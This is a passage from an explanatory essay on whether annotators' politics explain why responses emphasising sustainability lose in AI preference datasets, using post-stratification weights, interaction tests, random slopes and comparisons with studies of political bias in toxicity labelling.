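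This constraint supports Movva and colleagues' scepticism, but it depends on how they grouped the annotators. The average of −12 is for the centre and the left combined, and the two groups' averages may differ. Centrists make up about a third of the people who state a position. If they averaged −27 and the right always rejected sustainability, the left could be indifferent to it.

The table repeats the calculation for other groupings. Its lower rows use the American shares of all annotators, including those who did not place themselves.

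| Assumption about one group | Size of the group | Average that everyone else needs |
|---|---|---|
| The right always rejects sustainability (−100) | 25% of those who state a position | −12 |
| The right rejects it four times in five (−60) | 25% of those who state a position | −25 |
| The right always rejects it (−100) | 17% of all US annotators | −21 |
| The right and the unplaced reject it nine times in ten (−80) | 43% of all US annotators | 0 |
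| The left is indifferent (0) | 33% of all US annotators | −51 |
| The left favours it three times in five (+20) | 33% of all US annotators | −60 |

The fourth row shows that if the unplaced third of the pool were as hostile to sustainability as the right, the two groups could produce the entire loss without any dislike from the centre or left. This is unlikely, because it requires extreme hostility from a group most of whom say they don't think in left-right terms, but the shares alone do not rule it out.

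The fifth row, which separates the left from everybody else, is the more serious challenge, because the political divide it requires would be large but possible. If the left-leaning third had no objection to sustainability, the other two thirds would have to average −51 to produce the overall result, which means choosing the green response about one time in four. They would have to dislike a mention of sustainability slightly more than the average annotator dislikes paragraphs in place of lists, which is the dataset's strongest effect at −48. At the Indian shares, where fewer people call themselves left-leaning, the remainder would need to average only −42.

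The political shares rule out one political explanation, that a right-leaning minority lowers the win rate of a pool that is otherwise content. The left could still differ from everyone else. To test that, researchers need each group's own change in win rate, which can't be calculated from the shares.

### Reweighting the pool

A narrower question has a direct test. A pattern may exist because the pool's political mix differs from that of the population the developer cares about. This is a composition effect, and survey researchers have a standard method for removing one, called post-stratification. They divide the sample into groups, or strata, and give each person in a group the weight

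$$w_g = \frac{P_g}{S_g}$$

where *P* is the group's share of the target population and *S* its share of the sample. People from under-represented groups then count for more than one, and people from over-represented groups for less. If a dispreference is a composition effect, it should shrink once the weights are in place.

The American annotators who state a position are 44% left, 33% centre and 23% right. To match a population divided into equal thirds, each left-leaning annotator would get a weight of 0.75, each centrist about 1 and each right-leaning annotator 1.47. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the change in win rate is −25 on the left, −35 in the centre and −50 on the right. The unweighted average is −34, as in the data, and the weighted average is −37. Weighting makes the loss larger because right-leaning annotators are underrepresented and, in this example, the most hostile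 to sustainability. The same would hold for any figures in which hostility rises from left to right. An excess of conservatives in the pool therefore can't explain why sustainability loses, at least relative to an evenly divided public.

A pool's political make-up is only part of what people mean by a political explanation, though. In the example, a pool of only left-leaning annotators would still show a loss of 25 points. That loss might come from irrelevant responses or from something that left-leaning people themselves object to, and reweighting the annotators can't show which. And if the groups had the same preferences, reweighting would change nothing, however lopsided the pool was.

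Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, adapted post-stratification to annotated training data. They started from 3,000 tweets with many real judgements each, and simulated lenient annotators and strict ones, who were quicker to call a tweet offensive. The two kinds were equally common in the target population, but in one version of the dataset the lenient annotators outnumbered the strict ones by six to three. The formula gives the lenient annotators a weight of 0.75 and the strict ones 1.5. Eckman and colleagues scaled these weights to 1 and 2, then copied every strict judgement once so that it appeared twice.

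Models trained on the skewed data were poorly calibrated, misjudging what share of people would find a tweet offensive, and the error grew with the difference between the two kinds of annotator. Copying the judgements brought the error back to about the level of a representative pool. The models' accuracy on yes-or-no decisions barely differed between the datasets. A skewed pool can thus distort how strong a preference looks without changing which option is preferred, and for sustainability the strength needs explaining. For hate speech, which was rare in the data, the method helped only on the tweets that divided people most. The simulation was also an easy test of the method, because the groups used for weighting were exactly the groups that caused the disagreement. With real annotators, a researcher has to assume that the division between left and right is the one that matters.

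Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, did something similar with real data. They applied the lottery used to select citizens' assemblies to PRISM, either picking a panel that matches the American population or weighting all raters by their chance of selection. Models trained on the panel's ratings came closest to a set of principles drawn up by a representative group of Americans. But the panel was matched to the population on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, not on politics, so its political views may not have been representative. It also included people who lived in other countries, so an annotator with no involvement in American politics could fill an American quota.

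Matching has a drawback too, since it can exclude most of the people in a dataset. The largest panel that met all of Sana and colleagues' quotas had 145 members, out of a dataset of 1,500 people. Weighting keeps everyone but can make the results depend heavily on a few people. In the earlier release of Community Alignment, seven of the 434 French annotators (1.6%) were 55 or older. If a fifth of the target population were that old, each of the seven would count as about twelve people.

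*P* is also harder to find for politics. Official statistics cover age and gender but not ideology, so the target shares must come from a survey that asked the same question and gave the same options for not answering. Otherwise the third of annotators who did not place themselves have no counterpart in the population. The weights also assume that right-leaning annotators make the same choices as other right-leaning people would. That may not be true of annotators with a graduate degree and good English, as many of these have.

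### Political labels and environmental values

All of these calculations use political position as a stand-in for views on the environment, and it is a weak one. Of the Mechanical Turk workers in *In Crowd Veritas*, 28% were Republicans, yet 85% wanted more environmental regulation. Even if every non-Republican agreed, they would account for only 72 of the 85 points. The other 13 must have come from Republicans, so at least 46% of the Republicans in the sample were in favour. Sorting these workers by party would have put many supporters of regulation in the group expected to oppose it.

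The connection between general values and choices among chatbot responses may be weaker still. Zhang and colleagues built their 15,000-person survey around two value dimensions that sociologists had derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. These dimensions account for much of the difference between countries in that poll. When people chose between answers to everyday requests, the differences between countries largely disappeared, though people within each country still varied a great deal. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this happened because the prompts were everyday and non-political, and they warn against assuming that results from social surveys carry over to conversations with language models.

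A weak proxy can mislead in both directions. A mostly left-leaning pool might contain many people with little interest in the environment, which would make the 75% less reassuring. And if left- and right-leaning annotators treated sustainability alike, environmental values could still matter, because each group would contain people on both sides of the issue. These errors blur the comparison in the same way as wrong guesses from text. Asking each annotator one question about environmental regulation would remove most of this uncertainty and take very little effort.

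### Counting people and counting comparisons

The weighted average uses shares of comparisons, but the published figures count annotators, and the two can differ widely. In HH-RLHF, about 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the data, so the politics of the other 95 would have little effect on the average.

Comparisons are spread much more evenly across annotators in Community Alignment. The median annotator made 67 and the mean is about 65, so no small group dominates. But the most active annotator completed 249 conversations, against a median of 26, and Movva and colleagues' regression gives every pair of responses the same weight, whoever judged it. This affects the bound on how much right-leaning annotators could contribute. If they were a quarter of the annotators but each made about one and a half times as many comparisons as the others, they would supply 34% of the total. They could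 then produce the full 34-point loss by always rejecting sustainability, and the −12 required among everyone else would shrink to zero.

Sana and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing each rater's contribution by the number of comparisons that rater made, so that each rater counts equally before any weighting for representativeness. The same correction would work for the sustainability effect, but it would leave one source of imbalance. The relevant share is each annotator's share of the pairs in which only one response mentions sustainability, and annotators who write their own prompts partly determine how many of those pairs they see.

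The published tables allow a partial check on whether more active annotators have different politics. Zhang and colleagues list political shares for a demographically balanced group in each country, and for a second balanced group restricted to people with at least ten conversations. In the United States, the right makes up 15% of the first group and 18% of the second, and the left makes up 34% and 36%. In India, both shares differ by at most a point between the groups. Ten conversations is a low minimum when the median is 26, so the comparison provides little evidence about the most active annotators.

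## Left-leaning and right-leaning annotators compared within preference datasets

Community Alignment links every choice to the annotator's stated politics, so researchers can compare how left-leaning and right-leaning annotators chose, as well as how many of each there were. They can check whether the dislike of sustainability content differs between the two groups, by how much, and whether one group likes it.

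It is easy to confuse whether the two groups differ with how much they differ. If sustainability content lost 30 points among left-leaning annotators and 36 among right-leaning ones, a large enough dataset would show beyond reasonable doubt that the groups differ, but the difference would be small and both groups would still dislike the content.

### One slope for everyone or one for each group

To test for a group difference in effect, which statisticians call moderation or interaction, Movva and colleagues compare two regressions. One gives a feature the same effect on everybody:

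$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

Here *z* is the feature's value for the pair, rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1, and ℓ is again the difference in length. The slope β measures how strongly the feature affects the choice. With a slope of −0.28, each additional standard deviation of the feature multiplies the odds of winning by about 0.76.

The other regression adds an offset δ for the annotator's group *g*:

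$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + (\beta + \delta_g) z + \gamma \ell)$$

This version always fits at least as well, because it can set every offset to zero and become the simpler one. The likelihood ratio test shows whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce:

$$LR = 2\,(\ln L_{\text{offsets}} - \ln L_{\text{common}})$$

*L* is the probability that a fitted regression assigns to the annotators' choices. If the groups don't differ, LR follows a chi-squared distribution that depends on the number of extra offsets. Three political groups need two extra offsets, and the probability of a value at least as large as LR is then e^(−LR/2). An LR of 6 gives a p-value of 0.05, and an LR of 30 gives about 3 in 10 million.

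Movva and colleagues ran this test on 31 features. At a threshold of 0.05, one or two would pass by luck even if no group differed on anything. They therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of features tested. They did this separately for age, country, education, gender and politics. Five features passed for politics:

| What the response does | p-value for politics | After multiplying by 31 | Other groupings where the effect varies |
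|---|---|---|---|
| Offers cultural or spiritual reflections, not practical details | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 4 × 10⁻¹² | Education |
| Emphasises sustainability and eco-friendly options | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00001 | Country |
| Emphasises community or social ties | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.006 | None |
| Emphasises technological solutions | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.014 | Country, education |
| Discusses food or cooking | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 0.047 | None |

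The sustainability effect varies with politics and also with country, for which the p-value is 4.7 × 10⁻⁴, or 0.015 after correction. The correction covers the 31 features but not the five groupings. Correcting for all 155 tests would leave the p-value for politics far below the threshold, at 0.00005, but raise the p-value for country to 0.07.

Some of the other results are hard to explain by politics alone. The results for technology, community and food vary with annotators' politics, yet the gain for traditional, cautious choices that respect authority varies significantly with country and not with politics.

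Each grouping was tested separately, so a difference between left-leaning and right-leaning annotators could in principle come from something associated with politics. For example, left-leaning annotators are more common in the United States than in India, and annotators in the two countries may treat sustainability differently. However, if politics were only a stand-in for country, it would normally predict choices less well than country does, and it predicts them better. Age, education and gender are also unlikely to explain the difference, because the sustainability effect doesn't vary significantly with any of them.

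The published results leave out the offsets, so they don't show which side dislikes sustainability more.

### A slope for each annotator

Political groups contain people who disagree with each other. To measure disagreement between individuals, Movva and colleagues estimate random slopes, which means that each annotator *a* has a separate slope drawn from a common normal distribution:

$$\beta_a \sim N(\beta, \tau^2)$$

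The mean β describes the typical annotator, and the spread τ describes how much annotators differ. A separate regression for each annotator first estimates that person's slope and its standard error. These slopes vary more than people's real preferences do, because each is based on a limited number of choices. A second step removes the variation expected from the standard errors, leaving τ.

The spreads are fairly stable. Two standard methods of estimating them put the 31 features in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.97). When Movva and colleagues split the annotators into random halves and repeated the estimates, the correlation between the halves was 0.77. This check used only people with at least 200 annotations, about twice the median in their data, so it provides little evidence about occasional annotators.

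If slopes follow a normal distribution, the mean and the spread also give the share of annotators whose preference runs against the average:

$$\text{share with the opposite sign} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|\beta|}{\tau}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For sustainability the mean is −0.28 and the spread 0.22, so the share is Φ(−1.27), or about 10%. Roughly one annotator in ten would favour responses that emphasise sustainability.

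Movva and colleagues publish one such share, which provides a check on the method. They estimate that 18% of annotators prefer prose to lists. Their mean of −0.37 and spread of 0.42 give 19%, and rounding in those two inputs can explain the difference. The caption of their table calls the spread a variance, but a variance of 0.42 would give 28%, so the figure must be a standard deviation.

| What the response does | Mean slope | Spread | Annotators with the opposite preference |
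|---|---|---|---|
| Uses prose in place of lists | −0.37 | 0.42 | 19% |
| Writes drafts as prose without an outline or template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Offers cultural or spiritual reflections | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
| Emphasises sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Answers directly with practical suggestions | +0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Emphasises outdoor activities | −0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |

The last row shows that annotators can differ widely and still agree in sign. They differ much more over sustainability than over outdoor activities, but nearly all of them are on the negative side for sustainability. An annotator one standard deviation more favourable to sustainability than average would show a win-rate loss of about 8 points, and one equally far in the other direction would show a loss of about 56. Annotators barely differ over outdoor activities, but they fall on both sides of zero because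 the average is close to zero.

The 10% figure is an estimate that assumes a bell-shaped distribution, since nobody counted these annotators. A small group of committed environmentalists could make the true share larger without changing the mean or the spread much.

The spread also affects how far the p-value for politics can be trusted. The regressions with group offsets have no term for the individual annotator, so they treat 100 choices by one person as if they came from 100 people. But if annotators differ for reasons unrelated to politics, the left and the right will differ a little because of who happened to be recruited. With a spread of 0.22 and about 100 choices each, this roughly doubles the variance of a group's average slope and so halves the LR. For three political groups, the p-value would rise from 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ to about 0.0006, or 0.02 after correction, which is still significant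 but much weaker evidence. If the answers were divided into more groups, the result might not be significant. The difference between countries would not be significant after this adjustment.

### How large the political difference can be

Although the offsets are unpublished, the p-value puts a rough limit on their size. In a large dataset, a big difference between groups would produce a far smaller p-value than the one reported. The approximate relationship is

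$$LR \approx N \cdot I \cdot V$$

where *N* is the number of comparisons, *V* is the variance of the groups' slopes around their average, and *I* is the amount of information that one comparison gives about the slope, here about 0.2. With three groups, the reported p-value corresponds to an LR of 30.

*N* is uncertain. When the dataset held 192,000 comparisons, about 71,000 were in English, and annotators who state a political position made perhaps two thirds of those. Each choice among four responses can yield up to three pairs, so *N* probably lies between 46,000 and 140,000. The gap between left and right is then about 10 to 18 points of win rate, if the centre falls halfway between them. If filtering had removed half the data, the upper figure would be about 25.

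If right-leaning annotators are more hostile to sustainability content, a 15-point gap between left and right would fit a loss of 28 points on the left, 36 in the centre and 43 on the right. All three groups would reject the content heavily. Political group would explain only a small part of the disagreement between individual annotators, about 2% to 7% of the variance in their slopes.

This estimate is strong evidence against a possibility that the pool's political shares left open, in which the left is indifferent to sustainability and everyone else dislikes it intensely. A divide that deep would have produced an LR above 350. The random slopes are also evidence against it. If left-leaning annotators were indifferent on average, about half of them would slightly favour sustainability. At the American shares, that half would be 16% of the whole pool, more than the 10% estimated to favour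 it. Even if everyone in that 10% were on the left, they would make up less than a third of the left-leaning annotators in a pool divided like the American one, though just over half in a pool divided like the Indian one.

Annotators' politics therefore seems to affect how strong the dislike is, but the evidence doesn't show that politics causes it. Most of the loss appears to be common to left-leaning and right-leaning annotators, so their political differences can't explain that shared part.

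There is also little reason to expect conservatives to reject green products on principle. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) asked 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans six questions about environmentally friendly consumption. The average Republican was moderately supportive, but Democrats guessed that the typical Republican would be opposed, an error of about 1.5 standard deviations. Republicans' guesses about Democrats were only slightly off. Someone who shares the Democrats' misperception would find a political explanation of the sustainability result more plausible than Republicans' actual attitudes justify.

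### Topics that annotators choose for themselves

Even the modest gap between left-leaning and right-leaning annotators may not reflect a difference in preference. The test pools the annotators' own prompts with the prepared ones, so the two groups may have judged different mixes of topics. Because each group's change in win rate is a weighted average over topics, a different mix can produce a gap even if the groups have the same preferences on every topic.

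Suppose left-leaning and right-leaning annotators both favour sustainability content by 20 points when the prompt is about the environment and disfavour it by 40 points otherwise. If environmental prompts supply 20% of the left's sustainability pairs and 5% of the right's, the left will disfavour sustainability content by 28 points on average and the right by 37. The test would find a 9-point difference, close to the lower end of the estimate above, even though both groups judge answers the same way on every topic and politics affects only what they ask about.

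PRISM can't be used to compare left-leaning and right-leaning annotators, because Kirk and colleagues did not ask participants about their political leaning. But its ratings show how hard it is to separate people's preferences from the topics they discuss.

To reduce the problem, Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models using only participants who had held equal numbers of open, values-guided and controversial conversations. This left 1,246 people and 6,669 conversations. Rankings still differed by location. Compared with the overall ranking, one model fell four places among participants in the United States, another fell seven in Asia, and a third rose seven in Africa.

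These shifts reflect more than differences in taste. Even when groups have equal numbers of controversial conversations, one may discuss abortion and another immigration. The type of conversation also had a large effect. The model zephyr-7b did well on controversial subjects and poorly in open conversations, while claude-2 did the reverse. Small samples add noise too. When Kirk and colleagues drew 100 participants at random, the top ten models came out almost equally strong, so a shift of several places in a small regional group may mean little.

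*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), a much larger study, did record politics. For its HUMAINE project, Prolific had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 models, two at a time. Participants picked a subject and sent each message to both models at once. After at least three turns, they chose the better model or declared a tie. The researchers recruited separate groups of Democrats, Republicans and independents, and of supporters of five British parties.

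Their model of the votes is a Bradley-Terry model with group offsets and an allowance for ties. The advantage of model *i* over model *j* for a given participant is

$$\eta = (\theta_i - \theta_j) + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{3}}(u_i - u_j), \qquad u = u^{\text{age}} + u^{\text{ethnicity}} + u^{\text{politics}}$$

where θ is a model's general strength and *u* is the adjustment for the participant's groups. Estimating the three adjustments together matters. If Republicans in the sample are older and older people like a certain model, a regression on politics alone would attribute the liking to politics. The method also uses partial pooling, which pulls the adjustments towards zero unless the data support a difference, so that small groups don't produce large effects by chance.

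On average, a model's rank in a political group differed from its overall rank by 1.5 places. The average difference was 1.3 places for ethnic groups and 2.8 for age groups, so rankings varied considerably more by age than by politics. A difference of 1.5 places out of 28 is weak evidence of political disagreement, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable and a slight change in votes could reorder them.

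HUMAINE is also a limited test of the sustainability effect. It ranks models on their answers as a whole, so left- and right-leaning participants could disagree sharply about environmental content and still rank the models the same way, provided that all the models include about as much of it. The conversations were mostly about everyday matters, most often health, sport, technology, cooking and the arts. The result suggests that politics has little influence on which chatbot people like for such purposes. But since participants picked their own subjects, it can't show whether the small political differences came from what they liked or what they talked about.

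Average shifts in rank are the wrong measure of reversals in preference between groups. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which reuses the HUMAINE votes, describes a more suitable measure, the probability that two groups prefer opposite models in a pair, but estimating it requires many votes per pair. The analysis covers 15 models, which form 105 pairs, and has 2,998 votes from Republicans and 3,740 from Democrats, or about 29 and 36 per pair. If 55% of each party truly preferred the same model, samples of this size would show the parties preferring opposite models about 40% of the time. Raw counts of reversals would therefore greatly exaggerate political disagreement.

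### When everyone judges the same answers

Having people of all parties judge the same answers to the same prompts removes differences in topic. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall did this with openly political questions, such as whether to keep the death penalty. In *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, Harrison (2025) reports that more than 10,000 Americans rated the slant of answers that 24 models from eight companies gave to 30 questions.

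On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did. They saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw one in those of seven. The Community Alignment results suggest the same pattern for sustainability, a difference in strength but not in direction.

The quality ratings are more relevant to this question, because people can perceive a slant without disliking the answer. In *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay on the study, Hall reports that Republicans rated Republican-slanted answers higher than Democrats and independents did, and that Democrats rated Democratic-slanted answers higher than the others did. But all three groups gave much higher ratings, on average, to answers without a slant.

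This preference for neutrality could be partly circular, because the evaluators rated the slant themselves, and people who agree with an answer may see it as both fair and good. A separate experiment avoids this problem because the difference came from the instructions given to the models, not from the readers' opinions. Harrison reports that when researchers instructed models to take a neutral stance, people rated the answers as less biased and higher in quality.

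People's explanations also suggest that they can object to one-sidedness itself. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) asked participants what they liked or disliked about one-sided, balanced and default answers. Participants criticised one-sided answers for being one-sided more often than they criticised default answers for it. They rarely disliked balanced answers, and when they did, they more often complained of muddled writing or false balance. Some participants praised one-sided answers for their arguments about fairness and individual rights and for addressing a controversial subject.

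These findings concern prompts that invite a political answer, while most sustainability responses in Community Alignment answered requests about something else. They still offer a plausible reason why left-leaning and right-leaning annotators would both dislike those responses, since a response that puts the climate first without being asked is also one-sided.

In another study with shared prompts, *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) had 550 raters choose between two courses of action in 2,262 everyday dilemmas, with ten raters for each. In one dilemma, raters decided whether a manager should admit to a team frightened by layoffs that the manager is frightened too. Raters in both England and the United States chose the more assertive action, for example, 49% of the time, and the rate was similar across age groups and genders.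 These results might look like evidence that groups hardly differ.

The only characteristics the study reports are nationality, age and gender, so it provides no evidence about politics. Its averages could also conceal disagreement. Taubenfeld and colleagues wrote some dilemmas to favour the assertive action and others to favour the opposite, so two groups could disagree about many individual dilemmas and still both choose the assertive action about half the time.

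Community Alignment itself contains the material for a better political comparison. Zhang and colleagues had at least ten annotators judge each of 2,582 identical sets of a prompt and its responses. Researchers could restrict the test to these sets and give each pair of responses *s* its own intercept:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\alpha_s + \delta_g z_s)$$

The intercept absorbs the effects of the pair that all annotators share, including those of the prompt, the layout, and each response's length and relevance. The offset then measures how differently the political groups treat sustainability when they see the same pair. If the groups also differed on a feature that often accompanies sustainability, such as a lack of practical advice, the offset could pick that up too. This seems unlikely, since the preference for direct, practical answers varied with education but not significantly with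 politics.

The shared sets contain at least 25,820 choices, which is enough to be useful. If 13% involve sustainability, as in the English data, and each choice supplies one pair, left-leaning annotators would provide about 900 relevant judgements and right-leaning ones about 550. The gap between left and right would have a margin of error of about 10 points, small enough to detect a gap at the upper end of the estimate but not at the lower end. However, the test would measure only differences between the groups, because the intercepts would absorb any dislike that left and right share, whatever its cause.

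## Annotator politics in the labelling of toxic and misleading content

Several years before Community Alignment, researchers began comparing annotators' politics with their judgements of posts that might be toxic, hateful or misleading. The annotators did not write the posts, and several people judged each one, so a gap between left and right is much less likely to come from a difference in topics, which is the main weakness of comparisons within preference datasets. Some studies also measured beliefs about particular subjects, which helps to show whether politics itself predicts the labels or only stands in for those more specific beliefs.

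### Political position and more specific beliefs

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 American crowd workers rate the same 15 social media posts. Five expressed prejudice against Black people, five were harmless posts in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans), and five contained swear words that did not refer to any group. Workers rated how offensive and how racist each post was, then answered questions that measured seven attitudes. To measure racist beliefs, the researchers asked, for example, whether discrimination against minorities is no longer a problem in the United States. To measure traditionalism, they asked how much workers valued obedience, self-discipline and respect for their elders. They made an effort to recruit conservatives, who made up 29% of the sample, while 59% were liberal.

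The table gives the correlation between each attitude and a worker's average rating for a kind of post. A dash means the association was not significant.

| Worker's attitude or position | Anti-Black posts, rated as racist | African American English, rated as racist | Swearing, rated as offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | +0.09 | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | +0.53 | – | – |
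| Support for free offensive speech | −0.47 | – | – |
| Altruism | +0.44 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | +0.08 (borderline) | +0.17 |
| Empathy | +0.29 | – | – |
| Traditionalism | −0.24 | – | +0.25 |
| Belief in correct English | −0.17 | – | +0.11 |

How much the workers' politics mattered depended heavily on the kind of post. Politics accounted for 19% of the variance (the squared correlation) in their ratings of anti-Black posts, but only 3% in the same workers' ratings of posts with swearing and less than 1% for posts in African American English.

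Even for the anti-Black posts, a more specific belief seems to do most of the work. Politics and racist beliefs correlate at 0.70 in this sample, so each partly stands in for the other. A partial correlation shows how strongly politics (*P*) predicts the rating (*Y*) among people with the same racist beliefs (*B*):

$$r_{PY \cdot B} = \frac{r_{PY} - r_{PB}\, r_{BY}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{PB}^2)(1 - r_{BY}^2)}}$$

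The published correlations imply that politics predicts the rating at only −0.06 among people with the same level of racist beliefs, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Racist beliefs predict the rating at −0.41 among people with the same politics. Politics may still matter by influencing what people believe about race, and the belief scale has an advantage as a predictor because it asks about nearly the same thing as the rating. But an annotator's politics apparently predicted the label mainly because it indicated what the annotator thought about race.

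The same arithmetic explains why political position can be a poor proxy for views on the environment. When politics affects the label through a specific belief, the correlation between politics and the label is roughly the correlation between politics and the belief multiplied by the correlation between the belief and the label. If politics is only weakly correlated with the belief, left-wing and right-wing annotators will differ little in their labels, however much the belief matters.

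A second study by Sap and colleagues was closer to ordinary annotation work. In it, 173 workers rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post, and answered only one question per attitude. Workers with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less racist, but political position no longer significantly predicted these ratings. Politics was now clearly associated with ratings of posts in African American English, which conservatives rated as more racist. Specific beliefs predicted ratings of anti-Black posts in both studies, but the type of post for which political position mattered most differed between them.

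### An association of 0.27 from 34 annotators

If any content divides annotators by party, posts about elections should. For *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) recruited 34 American crowd workers to label 1,000 posts about the 2024 presidential election. Three workers labelled each post, making separate yes-or-no decisions about whether it contained conspiracy, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation or satire. This produced about 3,000 decisions for each label.

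To measure how far the labels depended on ideology, Wang and colleagues used Cramér's V. This statistic starts from a table that counts how often each ideological group applied a label. The chi-squared statistic χ² measures how far the counts depart from what one would expect if all groups applied the label equally often. It grows with the number of decisions *n*, and V removes this dependence:

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n \cdot m}}$$

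Here *m* is one less than the number of rows or columns in the table, whichever is smaller, so it is 1 for a yes-or-no label. V runs from 0, when the groups apply the labels at the same rates, to 1, when group membership determines the label. If two equally large groups together apply a label half the time, V is the difference between their rates, so a V of 0.27 would mean that one group applies it 63.5% of the time and the other 36.5%.

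For speculation, χ² was 222.49, which gives a V of 0.27. Squaring V gives 0.07, so ideology accounted for about 7% of the variance in that label. V was below 0.2 for the other labels, and was 0.06 for conspiracy.

V doesn't show direction, however, because it ignores the order of the groups. Centrists used the speculation label the most. Its correlation with position from left to right was about −0.07, so conservatives used it only slightly less than liberals. Most of the association therefore doesn't reflect a difference between left and right. Hate speech had a smaller V but a clearer trend, with annotators further to the right applying the label more often (a correlation of about 0.14).

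The small number of annotators is a bigger problem. Only three were Republicans and only one was very conservative, so the result for the very conservative group reflects one person's habits. Like the regressions with group offsets, the chi-squared test doesn't account for a few people making many decisions each. Suppose that personal habits, such as a general readiness to tick boxes, account for 30% of the variance in a label. Randomly sorting the 33 annotators who stated an ideology into five groups would capture an eighth of that 30% on average, which corresponds to a V of about 0.19. The speculation result is larger than that but isn't conclusive with so few people, and the weaker associations could easily come from individual habits.

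In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) repeated an earlier analysis of a dataset in which 262 people rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments. At first, several demographic differences were highly significant. Hispanic annotators, for example, rated comments 0.41 points lower than the comparison group on a five-point scale, with a p-value of about 2 in 10 million. When the model gave each annotator a personal baseline, the estimate barely changed, at 0.40, but its margin of error more than tripled and the p-value rose to 0.16. Every other significant demographic effect also lost its significance.

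Annotators' politics may affect how they use a label only when it has both a politically charged subject and a loose definition, though five labels and 34 people are weak evidence for a general rule. The definition of speculation began with "Circulates unverified claims for political advantage" and also mentioned partisan interests and echo chambers, so annotators had to judge a stranger's political motives to apply it. Conspiracy was just as political, since it included claims of stolen elections, but annotators agreed on it more than on any other label and ideology made little difference. Annotators agreed so little on satire that it seems to have been at least as ambiguous as speculation, yet its use did not differ notably by party.

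### Who reacts to what

Annotators can differ in how strict they are in general, or in how they react to particular content. A simplified version of the model that Maurer and colleagues used separates the two. The rating that annotator *a* gives to text *i* is

$$y_{ai} = \mu + u_a + v_i + \beta x_a + \gamma z_i + \delta x_a z_i + \varepsilon_{ai}$$

where *x* is a trait of the annotator, such as conservatism, and *z* is a property of the text, such as the number of slurs. The terms *u* and *v* are the personal baseline and a baseline for the text, and ε is noise. A trait that makes people stricter about everything appears in β. One that changes their reaction to certain texts appears in δ, the same kind of group difference in effect that researchers test for in preference data.

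Maurer and colleagues applied the full model to four datasets of harmful language, with up to 19 annotator characteristics and more than 300 measures of the text. They used a statistical method that pushes small or uncertain effects towards zero. For offensiveness in Reddit comments, seven effects remained. Five involved only properties of the text, such as the number of hateful words, and two combined a property of the text with an annotator trait. For hate speech, 15 effects remained, 11 of which involved only properties of the text. No annotator trait had an effect on its own in either dataset.

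These figures count effects, so they don't show that the text explains five-sevenths of the variance in the labels. Text also had more chances to produce an effect, since the offensiveness analysis included 113 linguistic features and only a handful of annotator traits. But the first study by Sap and colleagues also suggests that content matters more than the annotator. Annotators rated its anti-Black posts at least 2.4 standard deviations more offensive than its other posts, while men's and women's ratings of the anti-Black posts differed by about a third of a standard deviation.

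In the hate speech data, ideology mattered only in combination with other factors. Older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger ones, and the reverse was true among liberals. Ideology also changed how annotators reacted to words that express surprise, such as "disaster". Such combinations should be interpreted with caution. Another linked Hindu annotators to texts with slang and misspellings, but more Hindu annotators had happened to receive such texts, which they tended to rate as not hateful.

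In a large toxicity dataset, only two annotator characteristics had an independent effect on toxicity ratings in all three samples: whether the annotator was fine with seeing the comment and whether they thought it should be removed. Both are opinions about the individual comment and are nearly the same judgment as the toxicity rating, so they predict the rating but don't explain it.

Opposite reactions to different kinds of content can also cancel out in an average. In the studies by Sap and colleagues, conservatives were more lenient about anti-Black posts and stricter about posts in African American English. Someone who pooled the two kinds of post might conclude that politics made no difference. *ModelCitizens* (2025) reports differences by identity that could cancel out in the same way. Outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than Asian annotators did, but rated content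 about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did.

The sustainability effect could involve a cancellation of this kind. Left-leaning annotators might rate a response that recommends environmental regulation more favourably than right-leaning annotators do, but rate one that praises a company's green products less favourably. The feature that Movva and colleagues identified would cover both responses, so its modest political gap would understate how much the two groups disagree about each.

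Looking at each item separately avoids cancellation but requires many annotators. In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) searched for groupings that could explain why annotators' ratings of a post sometimes form two or more clusters. In the posts from Sap and colleagues and in the large toxicity dataset, which have about five or six annotators per item, some posts stayed divided within every possible group of three or more annotators. In two datasets with at least 70 annotators per item, they always found a group without such a division, although annotators there were already less divided overall. They conclude that about 20 annotators per item are enough. The shared sets in Community Alignment have at least ten, which would typically include about three left-leaning annotators and one or two right-leaning ones. To compare the two groups, researchers would have to combine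 many sets, and they should combine only sets with similar content.

### Group averages and individual labels

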